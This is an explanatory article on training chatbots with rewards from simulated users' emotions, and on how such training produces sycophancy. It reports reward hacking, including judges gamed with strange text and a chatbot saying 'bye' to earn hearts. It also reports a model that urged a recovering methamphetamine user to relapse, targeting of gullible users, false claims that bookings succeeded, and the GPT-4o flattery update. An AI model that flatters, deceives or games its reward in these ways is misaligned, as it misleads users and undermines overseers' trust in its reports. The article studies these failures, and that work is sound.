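| Lists five steps for a good apology | Too soon, because the sender still doesn't understand why they snapped | −4 | 42 |
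| Asks what was going on just before they hit send, and mentions that the colleague hadn't caused the delay | This is the conversation the sender hoped for | +9 | 51 |

The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100:

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

If the conversation ended after the third reply, the reward would be 0.51. Wang and colleagues tried two standard algorithms for improving a policy with such rewards. GRPO runs several conversations from the same starting point (four in this case) and makes the replies in the better ones more likely. PPO uses a second network to predict the reward and strengthens replies that do better than predicted. Suppose the other three conversations in a GRPO group had rewards of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.62. The conversation in the table is then slightly above the group's average of 0.47, so training makes all of its replies a little more likely,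 even the premature list of apology steps. Training makes such lists less likely only over many conversations, because they tend to appear in ones that end badly.

The score also differs slightly from valence, because the simulator's instructions define "emotion" as a mixture of how the character feels and how much they enjoy and take part in the conversation. A sender who likes the chat but still dreads tomorrow could score well, so an agent can earn reward just by making the conversation enjoyable.

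### What the training achieved

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They wrote 500 scenarios for training and 100 for testing. Each conversation has at most ten turns, though their appendix gives eight. The characters have eight kinds of hidden intention, in roughly equal numbers. Some want to vent, some want praise for what they did, and some want practical advice or a critical analysis of the problem. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character believes they did nothing wrong and wants the agent to agree, so training rewards the agent for agreeing whatever the facts are.

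The researchers told the model that its goal was to "improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". Solving the friend's problem isn't part of that goal, although it may be a way to reach it. In some runs the model also had to write out its thinking before each reply.

| Model | Score in support conversations | Ended below 10 | Score in ordinary chat | Ended below 10 in ordinary chat |
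|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 | 58% |
| PPO, with thinking | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 | 30% |
| PPO, without thinking | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 | 37% |
| GRPO, with thinking | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 | 42% |
| GRPO, without thinking | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 82.4 | 4% | 83.3 | 11% |

Before training, three quarters of the support conversations failed, meaning they ended with a score below 10. The best version gained 66 points in these conversations and nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models. In ordinary chat it gained only 24 points and 30% of its conversations still failed, so much of what it learned seems specific to comforting people. The training did little damage to other skills. The score on a mathematics test, for example, fell from 77.8 to 76.6.

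The model's manner moved from −4.5 to about +4 on a scale from −5 for solving problems to +5 for empathy. Praise and "deep empathy" became much more common, while advice stayed rare. Deep empathy, as the researchers define it, includes inferring what someone really wants, but also agreeing with their view and telling a similar story from one's own life, which a language model would have to make up.

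DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China, played the users in both training and testing. The test scenarios were new, but the same model rated the agent's replies. When Wang and colleagues made the simulated users more reserved and harder to please, the agent that had scored 79.2 scored 59.6. Real people could differ from the original simulated users much more than these harder ones did.

Training on the harder users didn't help either. The resulting model scored 66.4 with the original users and only 44.7 with the harder ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that harder users give a weak model too little positive feedback to learn what works. The original users reacted positively to 52% of a sample of supportive replies, and the harder ones to 33%. The original users could also respond well to general encouragement that did nothing for their goal. Being easier to please may make them better for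 training, but it also makes them a worse substitute for someone who needs help with a particular problem.

### What "verifiable" means

In mathematics, a reward is verifiable when a program can check the model's answer against the correct one. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue "non-verifiable" because it has no single correct reply. RLVER's reward is verifiable in a weaker sense. The simulator writes out how it gets from the persona, the conversation and the goals to each change in the score, so a developer can read why the score fell by 4 after the list of apology steps.

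The usual alternative is a *reward model*, a network that has learned to output a score, often with no explanation. Agents trained this way tend to find replies that the network overrates, a form of reward hacking (also called *reward gaming*). Written reasons from a simulator make this easier to spot, but they can't show that a real sender would have felt the same way. A simulator biased toward flattery could still give coherent reasons for its scores.

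The evidence that SAGE's scores match human feelings is thin. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the final scores and ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about how well a helper understands and respects a client. But the ratings came from DeepSeek-V3 rather than a human client. The model played the user, wrote the user's private thoughts, and then rated those thoughts against the questionnaire, so the correlation mainly shows that its outputs are consistent with each other.

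Consistency does have some value in training, as Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, explain. If the simulator learned alongside the agent, it might become easier to please, and the reward would rise without any improvement in the agent. They therefore keep the simulator fixed and change which users the agent practises on. Each character can be more or less open, upset and trusting, in 24 combinations. If the agent succeeds with a share $p$ of a certain kind of user, the value of further practice is

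$$1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

plus a bonus for kinds of user it has rarely met. A success rate of 50% gives a value of 1, while 90% gives only 0.2 because the agent has little left to learn there. This method raised the SAGE score of Qwen3-8B, another small model, from 53.87 to 79.24, compared with about 72 for training that chose users evenly.

### Scoring a reply against its alternatives

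The score is a poor measure of the latest reply's quality. A skilful reply to a furious user may leave the score at 30, while a clumsy reply to a cheerful one may leave it at 80. *MICA* (2026), a training method for emotional support, instead rewards the change from one turn to the next, as the children's chess companion did. It represents the user's unmet needs as a point in three-dimensional space, where the origin means that every need has been met. A reply that moves the user from a distance of 5 to 4 earns a reward of 1.

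Another option is to compare several replies to the same message. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, did this with LUSTER, a system for tasks such as finding and booking a hotel. The system generates several possible replies, and a simulated user reacts to each with a positive, neutral or negative emotion, worth $m = +1$, 0 or −1. The reward for reply $i$ is

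$$r_i = \frac{m_i - \bar{m}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average over the replies and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose a user is angry about a lost booking, and three of four replies leave them angry while one leaves them neutral. The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the calming reply earns about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. The system gets credit for calming the user, even though the user isn't happy yet.

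This gives a fairer measure of how much a reply affected the user's feelings, but it doesn't make those feelings a better guide to the user's interests. If reassurance pleases the email sender more than honesty, a reassuring reply still scores higher than an honest one. Feng and colleagues could test for this kind of problem because they could check whether a hotel booking met the user's requirements.

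| Reward used in training | Tasks completed | Average user sentiment, from −1 to 1 | Details omitted or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only imitation of human operators | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Sentiment | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Task success | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

When sentiment was the only reward, the simulated users were happiest, but the system completed the fewest tasks and got more details wrong. With a different underlying model, however, the same reward raised task completion from 47.5% to 49.8%. Rewarding both sentiment and success gave the highest completion rate with either model, although sentiment rose much less than when it was rewarded alone.

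Feng and colleagues also asked paid participants to try the system. The full version averaged 4.22 out of 5 for sentiment, and a version without emotion features or reinforcement learning averaged 4.05. The full version also asked clarifying questions more often. The simpler version also lacked the reward for task success, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the emotion reward. The researchers report a statistically significant improvement only over an older system.

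### Credit for each turn

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of a bad reply getting credit because it belongs to a good conversation. Its simulator keeps two scores from 0 to 100. One measures negative emotion, such as anger or despair, and the other measures the user's trust in the agent and willingness to engage with it. Each scenario defines a starting point, a realistic success and a clear failure for both scores. The scores are then rescaled so that the start is 0, success is +1 and failure is −1, with proportional values in between.

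Suppose the email sender's negative emotion falls from 80 to 55, where 30 is success and 100 is failure. That is halfway to success, so it counts as +0.5. If the relationship score drops from 45 to 36, where 0 is failure, that is a fifth of the way to failure and counts as −0.2. The reward is the average, 0.15. The agent has calmed the sender but lost some of their trust. A single mood score might not have shown that loss.

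Zhu and colleagues then adjust the credit for each turn:

$$A_\tau = A + \alpha\,(p_\tau - \bar{p})$$

Here $A$ is how well the whole conversation did compared with others from the same start, $p_\tau$ is the improvement at turn $\tau$ as a fraction of the 100-point scale, $\bar{p}$ is the average improvement per turn, and $\alpha$ is 15. Suppose the three replies to the email sender changed both scores by 6, −4 and 9 points. The adjustments are then +0.35, −1.15 and +0.80. If $A$ is 0.5, the apology list ends up with −0.65, so training makes it less likely even though the conversation went well. The adjustments add up to zero, so they shift credit between turns but keep the average across the conversation at $A$.

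With this method, Qwen3-8B improved from −22.4 to +22.4 on a scale from −100 to 100. Without the credit for each turn, it reached only −4.9. Larger models have a different weakness, which is keeping a boundary while the user pushes against it. Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models on four kinds of scene, including comforting someone and repairing trust after the agent's own mistake. All 15 scored below zero on the boundary scenes, though newer models may do better. Training brought Qwen3-8B from −21.4 to +0.2 on those scenes, so it roughly stopped making matters worse.

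EIBench also provides better evidence than SAGE about whether simulators can be trusted, because it compares their rankings with human judgements. People talked to pairs of anonymous models in the same scenarios and chose the one that handled the situation better, giving more than 4,000 judgements. Their ranking of the models correlated at 0.82 with the main simulator's ranking and at 0.70 with a second simulator's. However, these people were acting out scenarios and may not have been upset themselves.

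Two of the models ranked higher when they also simulated the users, though. Qwen3-Max ranked third with itself as the user and eleventh with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself as the user and tenth with Qwen3-Max. Training with one simulator gave a similar advantage. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with Qwen3-Max as the user beat all 15 tested models when Qwen3-Max simulated the users, but seven of them beat it when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Its score rose from 3.4 to 28.7 with Qwen3-Max and from 5.8 to 18.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so some of what it learned carried over.

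Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Zhu and colleagues report a SAGE score of 16.3 for Qwen3-8B before training, while Wei and colleagues report 53.87. The two teams must have run or scored the test differently.

### Judges that learn what empathy looks like

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a companion model with rewards from two language models acting as judges, instead of a simulated user's emotion score. The agent earns a point when the first judge ranks its reply above a reference answer of middling quality for empathy, and another when the second judge classifies the reply as written by a human. The team trained both judges on text from other models and conversations between people.

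The team distrusts users' accounts of what they want. For example, someone may say they like enthusiastic replies but prefer calm, practical help when stressed. The empathy judge therefore infers the user's needs from the recent conversation. This could help an email sender who can't say what would make them feel better, but the judge can also override a sender's clearly stated preference.

Echo-N1's agent learned to game its reward during training. When the team used leading general-purpose models to judge whether replies sounded human, the reward kept rising while the agent produced stranger and stranger text. The team then trained two judges. One was given only the reply and was right 91% of the time, both on ordinary examples and on a collection of the agent's earlier attempts to game the reward. The other was also given the conversation, and was right 89% of the time on ordinary examples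 but only 31% on the gaming attempts. Yet the reply-only judge worked worse in training, because the agent learned to write natural-sounding lines that made no sense in the conversation. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples can be a poor guide to how well it will hold up when an agent is trained against it.

The empathy judge has a related weakness with unfamiliar replies. It chose the better reply in 93% of familiar cases, but in only 69% when a different model wrote the replies. Training changes how an agent writes, so it can push the agent towards replies that the judge assesses poorly.

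In comparisons by an automated judge, Echo-N1 beat the model it started from 80% of the time, but it beat Kimi-K2, a general-purpose model, only 38% of the time. For a separate test with simulated users, the team used three models to do the work that one model does in SAGE. One plays the user and isn't shown the scoring criteria, another steers the story, and a third does the scoring. This makes it harder for the simulated user to drift towards whatever gets the agent a good score.

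### Emotion beside other goals

Other methods break the reward into parts. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) keeps separate rewards for emotional and cognitive improvement, and weights them by what the simulated user needs at each turn. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* proposes that a user may need reassurance first, then understanding, then guidance. With weights like these, the list of apology steps could score badly at the second turn and well at the sixth.

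Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, add a limit on harm. They have in mind apps for people with depression or addiction, where a message that keeps someone using the app may also upset them. Their reward adds up engagement and emotional fit, and subtracts a penalty for safety violations. A penalty alone leaves the agent free to accept a violation that brings in enough engagement. They therefore also track a cost $C$ for emotional or ethical harm and require its expected discounted total to stay below a threshold $d$:

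$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\right] \le d$$

In training, the agent maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. Whenever the measured cost exceeds the limit $d$, the algorithm raises $\lambda$, which penalises further harm more heavily until the agent changes its behaviour. If the limit is 0.1, the measured cost is 0.3 and the step size is 0.5, then $\lambda$ rises by $0.5 \times (0.3 - 0.1) = 0.1$.

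Keerthana and Gupta give formulas and a plan for testing them on simulated users, but no results. The limit applies to an average, so an agent could satisfy it while seriously harming a few people. It also covers only what the designers count as harm. If that leaves out deception, the agent can still keep the email sender happy by deceiving them.

### What a builder has to choose

A builder first has to choose whose reactions count. All the emotion scores above measure the person in the conversation, but a second simulator could play the colleague, who either receives an apology the next morning or doesn't. That would give the honest reply credit it doesn't get now. However, the simulated colleague would be partly guesswork, because the agent has only the sender's account.

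The timing of the measurement also matters. Simulators usually give emotion readings during a conversation or at its end. A simulator could also produce readings for the following week, but they would be based on made-up events. Real users could report what happened that week, but many would never answer, and other events would also have affected their mood.

Relative scoring is much easier with simulated users. A developer can rewind a simulator and try four replies to the same message, but a real email sender's reaction to a second reply would be influenced by the first. With real users, the developer would have to give different replies at random to many people in similar situations and compare the averages. A sensible compromise is to explore with simulated users, where a terrible reply hurts no one, and keep real people's ratings for testing, so that the simulated users that supply the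 reward aren't also used to evaluate the agent.

Finally, the builder has to decide whether emotion should be the only objective. LUSTER's results favour combining it with something that can be checked, such as a hotel booking, but the email sender's chat has no such outcome. A separate judge could instead compare the reply with the facts the sender gave and award points if the reply doesn't deny that the email was unfair. The builder would still have to decide how many points to award. In the earlier invented readings, valence at the end of the chat was three points higher after the reassuring reply than after the honest one, so training would favour the honest reply only if accuracy earned more than three points.

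## What agents learn when pleasing people is rewarded

An agent that trains on simulated users is rewarded for pleasing them, and some of them want to hear that they did nothing wrong. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used RLVER to test what an agent learns from such users. They count 123 of RLVER's 500 simulated users (24.6%) as privately wanting this kind of validation. That count must include more than the 66 who want the agent to agree with them.

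An agent could earn reward from these validation-seekers by identifying and endorsing them while staying candid with everyone else, or by endorsing everyone more readily. An *endorsement* is a reply that tells the user they are not in the wrong and names no fault of theirs. An agent that endorses everyone more readily might not tell the truth to an email sender who really wants to know whether they behaved badly.

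### Changing only the mix of users

Zhang and colleagues started from the same small model as RLVER, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and varied only the share of validation-seekers, which was 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. At each of 100 training steps, the agent had four conversations with each of 32 simulated users. A newer model, Qwen3.6, played the users, and the agent couldn't see what any of them wanted. The team trained one model on the 12% mix and three on each of the others.

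They tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had found half of these posters at fault and half not. Its members heard only the poster's side, so their verdicts could be mistaken, but the verdicts don't come from a language model. Qwen3.6 and a model from another family, Gemma-4, then judged whether each of the models' replies endorsed the poster, challenged them or did neither. Two people also labelled 150 of the replies. On the 132 where they agreed, each judge matched them at least 96% of the time. The judges rarely mistook kindness for endorsement. They labelled only 7 of 52 warm replies as endorsements when the reply also named the poster's fault.

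The model endorsed 34% of at-fault posters before training and 34–36% after training without validation-seekers. Every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the mix raised the endorsement rate by about 3 points as measured by Qwen3.6, and about 4 as measured by Gemma-4. Individual runs varied a good deal around this trend.

The team also added a request to each post, such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly". The table shows the average change from the original model across the runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers.

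| What the at-fault poster wrote | Rise in endorsement, judged by Qwen3.6 | Rise in endorsement, judged by Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| The post and a request for honesty | 11.1 points | 15.0 points |

The request blocked 13% of the rise as measured by Qwen3.6's labels, but the margin of error runs from −18% to 34%, so it may have blocked none. The request was a weak safeguard even before training, lowering endorsement by 4 points at most. This experiment found no measurable protection from a request similar to the email sender's standing instruction to be told about bad behaviour, which had looked like a good way for users to choose honesty. Larger models may follow such a request better, but this experiment didn't test any.

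The same thing happened with a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When half of its simulated users were validation-seekers, its endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty rose by about 20 points. Endorsement also rose by 6 points in one Llama run without validation-seekers, so they may not explain the whole increase.

### A lower bar

The trained models might have become worse at recognising fault, or they might recognise it as well as before but need less reason to endorse someone. Signal detection theory can separate these explanations.

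We can picture the model as giving each post a score for how blameless the poster seems, and endorsing everyone who scores above a threshold. Blameless posters score higher on average than posters at fault, but the two groups' scores overlap. *Discrimination*, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, $c$, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. A lower criterion means the model endorses people more readily.

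Nobody can observe these scores, but both quantities can be worked out from the share of not-at-fault posters that the model endorses, $H$, and the share of at-fault posters that it endorses, $F$. The formulas are standard in psychology, and *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* applies them to people doing tiring tasks:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

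Here $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The original model endorsed 61% of not-at-fault posters and 34% of at-fault ones. $z(0.61)$ is 0.28 and $z(0.34)$ is −0.41, so the model's discrimination is 0.69 and its criterion is 0.07.

Suppose that endorsement of at-fault posters rises to 50%, roughly what the trend predicts when half the users are validation-seekers. Then $z(F)$ is 0. If discrimination is still 0.69, $z(H)$ must be 0.69, which corresponds to endorsing about 75% of not-at-fault posters. If the model had instead become worse at recognising fault, endorsement of not-at-fault posters might have stayed at 61%.

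| | At-fault posters endorsed | Not-at-fault posters endorsed | Discrimination | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34% | 61% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Lower bar | 50% | about 75% | 0.69 | −0.35 |
| Worse at recognising fault | 50% | 61% | 0.28 | −0.14 |

The results look like a lower bar for endorsing posters. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered that bar (the criterion) by 0.46 as measured by Qwen3.6 and by 0.69 as measured by Gemma-4. The models' ability to distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't did not fall, and may have risen slightly. The models trained on RLVER's own mix endorsed 67–78% of not-at-fault posters, up from 61%.

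A lower bar for endorsement also benefits some posters. In the worked example, about 70 more of the 500 blameless posters are rightly told they did nothing wrong, though 80 more of the 500 at-fault posters are told this too. If withholding endorsement from an at-fault poster counts as correct, the model is right about 63% of the time both before and after the bar drops. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A blameless poster who is criticised loses some reassurance. An email sender who is wrongly cleared may never apologise, which also hurts the colleague. Training set the bar according to how many simulated users liked being endorsed, without accounting for these harms.

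### Why the bar moves for everyone

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give a mathematical account of this kind of drift in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually rewards good replies and penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal outcome, the probability of each reply is its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescaled, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how much weight training gives to reward relative to staying close to the original model. When $\beta$ is small, the model agrees with users' false beliefs more often after training if agreeing replies earn more reward on average than correcting ones.

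Suppose that every endorsing reply to a post earns $r_1$ and every other reply earns $r_0$. Then the formula simplifies to

$$\text{new odds of endorsing} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\beta (r_1 - r_0)}$$

An agent that can't tell what each user wants learns from the average reward across users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that validation-seekers give 0.9 for an endorsement and 0.3 for anything else, while other users give 0.6 either way. The gap in average reward, $r_1 - r_0$, is then 0.6 times the share of validation-seekers, which is zero when there are none, about 0.15 at RLVER's 24.6% and 0.3 at 50%. This would explain why the model's endorsement rate didn't change without validation-seekers and why it rose with their share.

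If the reward doesn't depend on who was at fault, the gap is the same for at-fault and blameless posters, so training multiplies the odds of endorsing by the same number for both. Going from 34% to 50% multiplies the odds by 1.94. The same increase takes blameless posters from 61% to 75%, which matches the signal detection result. This is only a sketch, because it treats all the posts in a group as alike, but it shows how a reward that ignores fault can make the model endorse more posters without making it worse at telling the two groups apart. It also implies that endorsement rates change most for borderline cases. A damning post that the model endorsed 2% of the time would rise only to about 4%. An unfair email sent under pressure is probably closer to the borderline.

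Users who prefer candour could cancel the effect. If the other users gave 0.5 for an endorsement and 0.7 for a challenge, the gap at 24.6% would be almost zero. But training can reward a challenge only if the model tries one, and Zhang and colleagues found it rarely did. During training, the model's endorsement rate rose from 71% to 92% even with simulated users whose goal was to reflect on or analyse what had happened.

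In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove a related result for training on people's choices between replies. When the learner can't see what distinguishes people, it combines their preferences by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. Here too, everyone gets replies that reflect the whole population's preferences.

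Zhang and colleagues also tested other explanations, including whether any large change to a model raises endorsement. Models trained with more validation-seekers had moved further from the original model, but among models that had moved equally far, those trained with more validation-seekers still endorsed more. Endorsement changed by no more than 3 points in any Qwen model trained without validation-seekers.

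The emotion score itself could also have caused the shift, so the team replaced it with a 1-to-10 rating of the whole conversation. The rater didn't see the user's profile or emotion score, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, raising the share of validation-seekers from 0 to 50% still increased endorsement by 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotion score (both judged by Qwen3.6). The rater could still see how the user reacted, and its ratings correlated at 0.76 with the emotion scores. A developer who switches from rewarding happiness to rewarding "good conversations" may therefore get much the same agent.

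### When the agent can tell who wants what

The results changed when the agent could see each user's goal during training, either in its instructions or in the user's first message. The trained model endorsed at least 96% of the posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. When posters stated other goals, it endorsed fewer of the at-fault ones than the original model had, by 5 to 31 points according to Qwen3.6. Requests for honesty now worked much better, although the model still endorsed at-fault posters who made them about 3 points more often than before training.

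This is better for an email sender who wants the truth. But the model's endorsements still didn't match who was at fault any more closely than the original model's did, because the user's stated goal determined the answer. Zhang and colleagues don't propose this as a remedy, since most real users never state such a goal.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, theft or drug use. Most gave high ratings to sound advice, but "gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the others sound advice.

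In a run with 10% gameable users, the model urged a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days to take a small hit to get through his shifts. His profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot. When the profile instead listed character traits typical of the other users, the model behaved safely. The model wrote out its reasoning in this run and almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer who checked the reasoning for signs of ill intent could easily have been reassured.

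A profile that describes someone as gullible is a strong hint, so the researchers tried weaker ones. Half of the users in these tests were gameable. In one version, the only difference was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to target the people who liked red. In another, both groups had identical profiles and opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

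So whether training produces targeting or a lower bar for everyone depends largely on what the agent can see. Let $q$ be the probability, given everything visible, that a user will reward endorsement. Endorsing them gains $a$ if they do and loses $b$ if they don't, so it pays when

$$q > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, endorsement earns more reward than candour when $q$ is above 25%. If 2% of users reward endorsement and the agent cannot tell which ones, $q$ is 2% for everyone and candour earns more. If the profile mentions a trait that is 100 times as common among those users as among others, $q$ rises to 67% for anyone with the trait, and the agent earns most by endorsing only users who have it. If half of all users reward endorsement and the agent again cannot tell which ones, $q$ is 50% for everyone, so the agent earns most by endorsing them all, including those who wanted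 the truth. Real training stops well short of these extremes, partly because of the penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Opening messages from RLVER's users reveal little about whether they want validation. Guesses based on these messages are right 63% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of user, compared with 50% by chance. If the guesses are equally accurate for both kinds, they raise $q$ from 24.6% to 36% at most. A model has even less to go on with paid raters who judge written replies. As Williams and colleagues point out, it usually has no information about the rater who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

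A chatbot that remembers its users can more easily target them, while one that sees only a single anonymous message is more likely to lower its standards for everyone. The same training could do some of both, since 20% of other users also got harmful replies. It's less clear how meaningful a clue must be to lead to targeting. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an arbitrary tag that identified validation-seekers didn't lead to it. But they tried this only once, and the run was unusual in other ways, so the favourite-colour result seems to be better evidence.

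### Released models and the tests they pass

Developers have released several models trained for empathy. Zhang and colleagues compared six of them with the models they were built from, using posts by people who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Five of the six endorsed more of these posters than their original models did, according to both judges. The rise was only 3 to 6 points for the version of RLVER trained with GRPO, but Kardia-R1's endorsement rate rose from 30% to 64% as judged by Qwen3.6. The team had predicted in writing that two of the models would show the effect, and one of them, MINT-4B, didn't clearly show it. These comparisons are also weaker evidence than the controlled runs, because each model differs from its original in training data, reward and method, as well as in any mix of users.

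A developer who checked the team's own trained models with standard tests would probably have noticed nothing.

| Test | Result after training | Why it could miss the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Validation score from ELEPHANT, the benchmark that supplied the Reddit posts | Between 8 points lower and 2 points higher | Usually counts a warm reply as validating even if it names the poster's fault |
| SycophancyEval | Qwen models within about 4 points of the original | Tests things like whether a model changes a factual answer to suit the user |
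| EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence | 48 to 58, against 50.3 originally | Random variation between runs was larger than any effect of the user mix |

Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points over the same period. The shift appears in a test that scores at-fault and blameless posters separately and includes requests for honesty.

Williams and colleagues also found that their most harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ at all, because the tests contained nothing to trigger the harmful behaviour.

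### Penalties and filters

An obvious remedy is to reduce the reward for endorsement. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In the simple example above, where the gap is 0.15 at RLVER's mix, this correction would take 0.15 off the reward for every endorsing reply. That would also discourage endorsements that people deserve, and penalising only the undeserved ones would require knowing who was at fault.

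Zhang and colleagues tried their own penalties, with erratic results. One that depended on fault removed the problem in one run, reduced it in another and failed in a third, though it protected deserved validation better than a blanket penalty did. They don't recommend any of the penalties. They suggest working on the bar instead, for instance by adding simulated users who reward the model for challenging them, because the models still recognise fault as well as before.

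Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the agent booked tickets with a tool that always failed. Filtering stopped the agent from falsely telling users that their booking had gone through, but the agent learned to talk them out of booking instead, which was harder for the filter to recognise as harmful.

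### Feedback from real users

All of these experiments used simulated users, and Zhang and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether real users would produce the same lower bar. Companies have evidence about what happens when real people's reactions are used as a reward, but it doesn't separate users who were at fault from those who weren't.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would react to a message with a heart emoji, then randomly assigned real users to different versions. The version trained most heavily on hearts received 28% more of them, a rise from about 0.10% of messages to 0.13%, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and said "bye" four times as often, sometimes turn after turn. People often leave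 a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot had learned to say goodbye to get one. A version trained less heavily on hearts received 10% more of them and lost only 4% in helpfulness.

Another Meta team, which builds chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, decided against using such signals directly as a reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learns to flatter. Users also rarely give one to a clarifying question, even if it leads to a good answer later. An agent trained this way would be rewarded less for asking the email sender whether they want comfort or advice. The team now uses predicted thumbs-ups as only one of several scores for choosing example replies for the model to imitate.

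The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

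The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can favour more agreeable replies. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the formula above, the new signal would have widened the gap between the rewards for agreeing and for correcting. But the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent information, and OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed. The company has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, which would be consistent with targeting, but has no evidence that this happens broadly. Its account therefore doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings, or whether the model became more likely to agree with everyone.

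OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The update did well on the other behaviour tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the training reward, so they were a poor check on whether that reward had gone wrong.

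In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Ratings collected later should reveal reassurance that fails within a week, but not a deception that users still believe when they give the rating.

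## Whether a warmer manner costs accuracy

Rewarding agents for pleasing users taught them to endorse people more readily, so a developer might instead change only how the agent sounds. *Warmth* means a manner that signals friendliness and care, and in principle a reply can be warm without agreeing with the user. A chatbot could warmly tell the email sender that the email was unfair. Two teams have tested whether language models can keep manner separate from content, and they disagree about the results.

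### Five models that learned to sound friendlier

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound like a close, supportive friend while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten replies. This method, *supervised fine-tuning*, trains a model on examples instead of a reward.

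The original and warm models answered questions with checkable answers. The warm models' error rate was higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, a user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm one replied that many people believe he did and that declassified documents support the idea.

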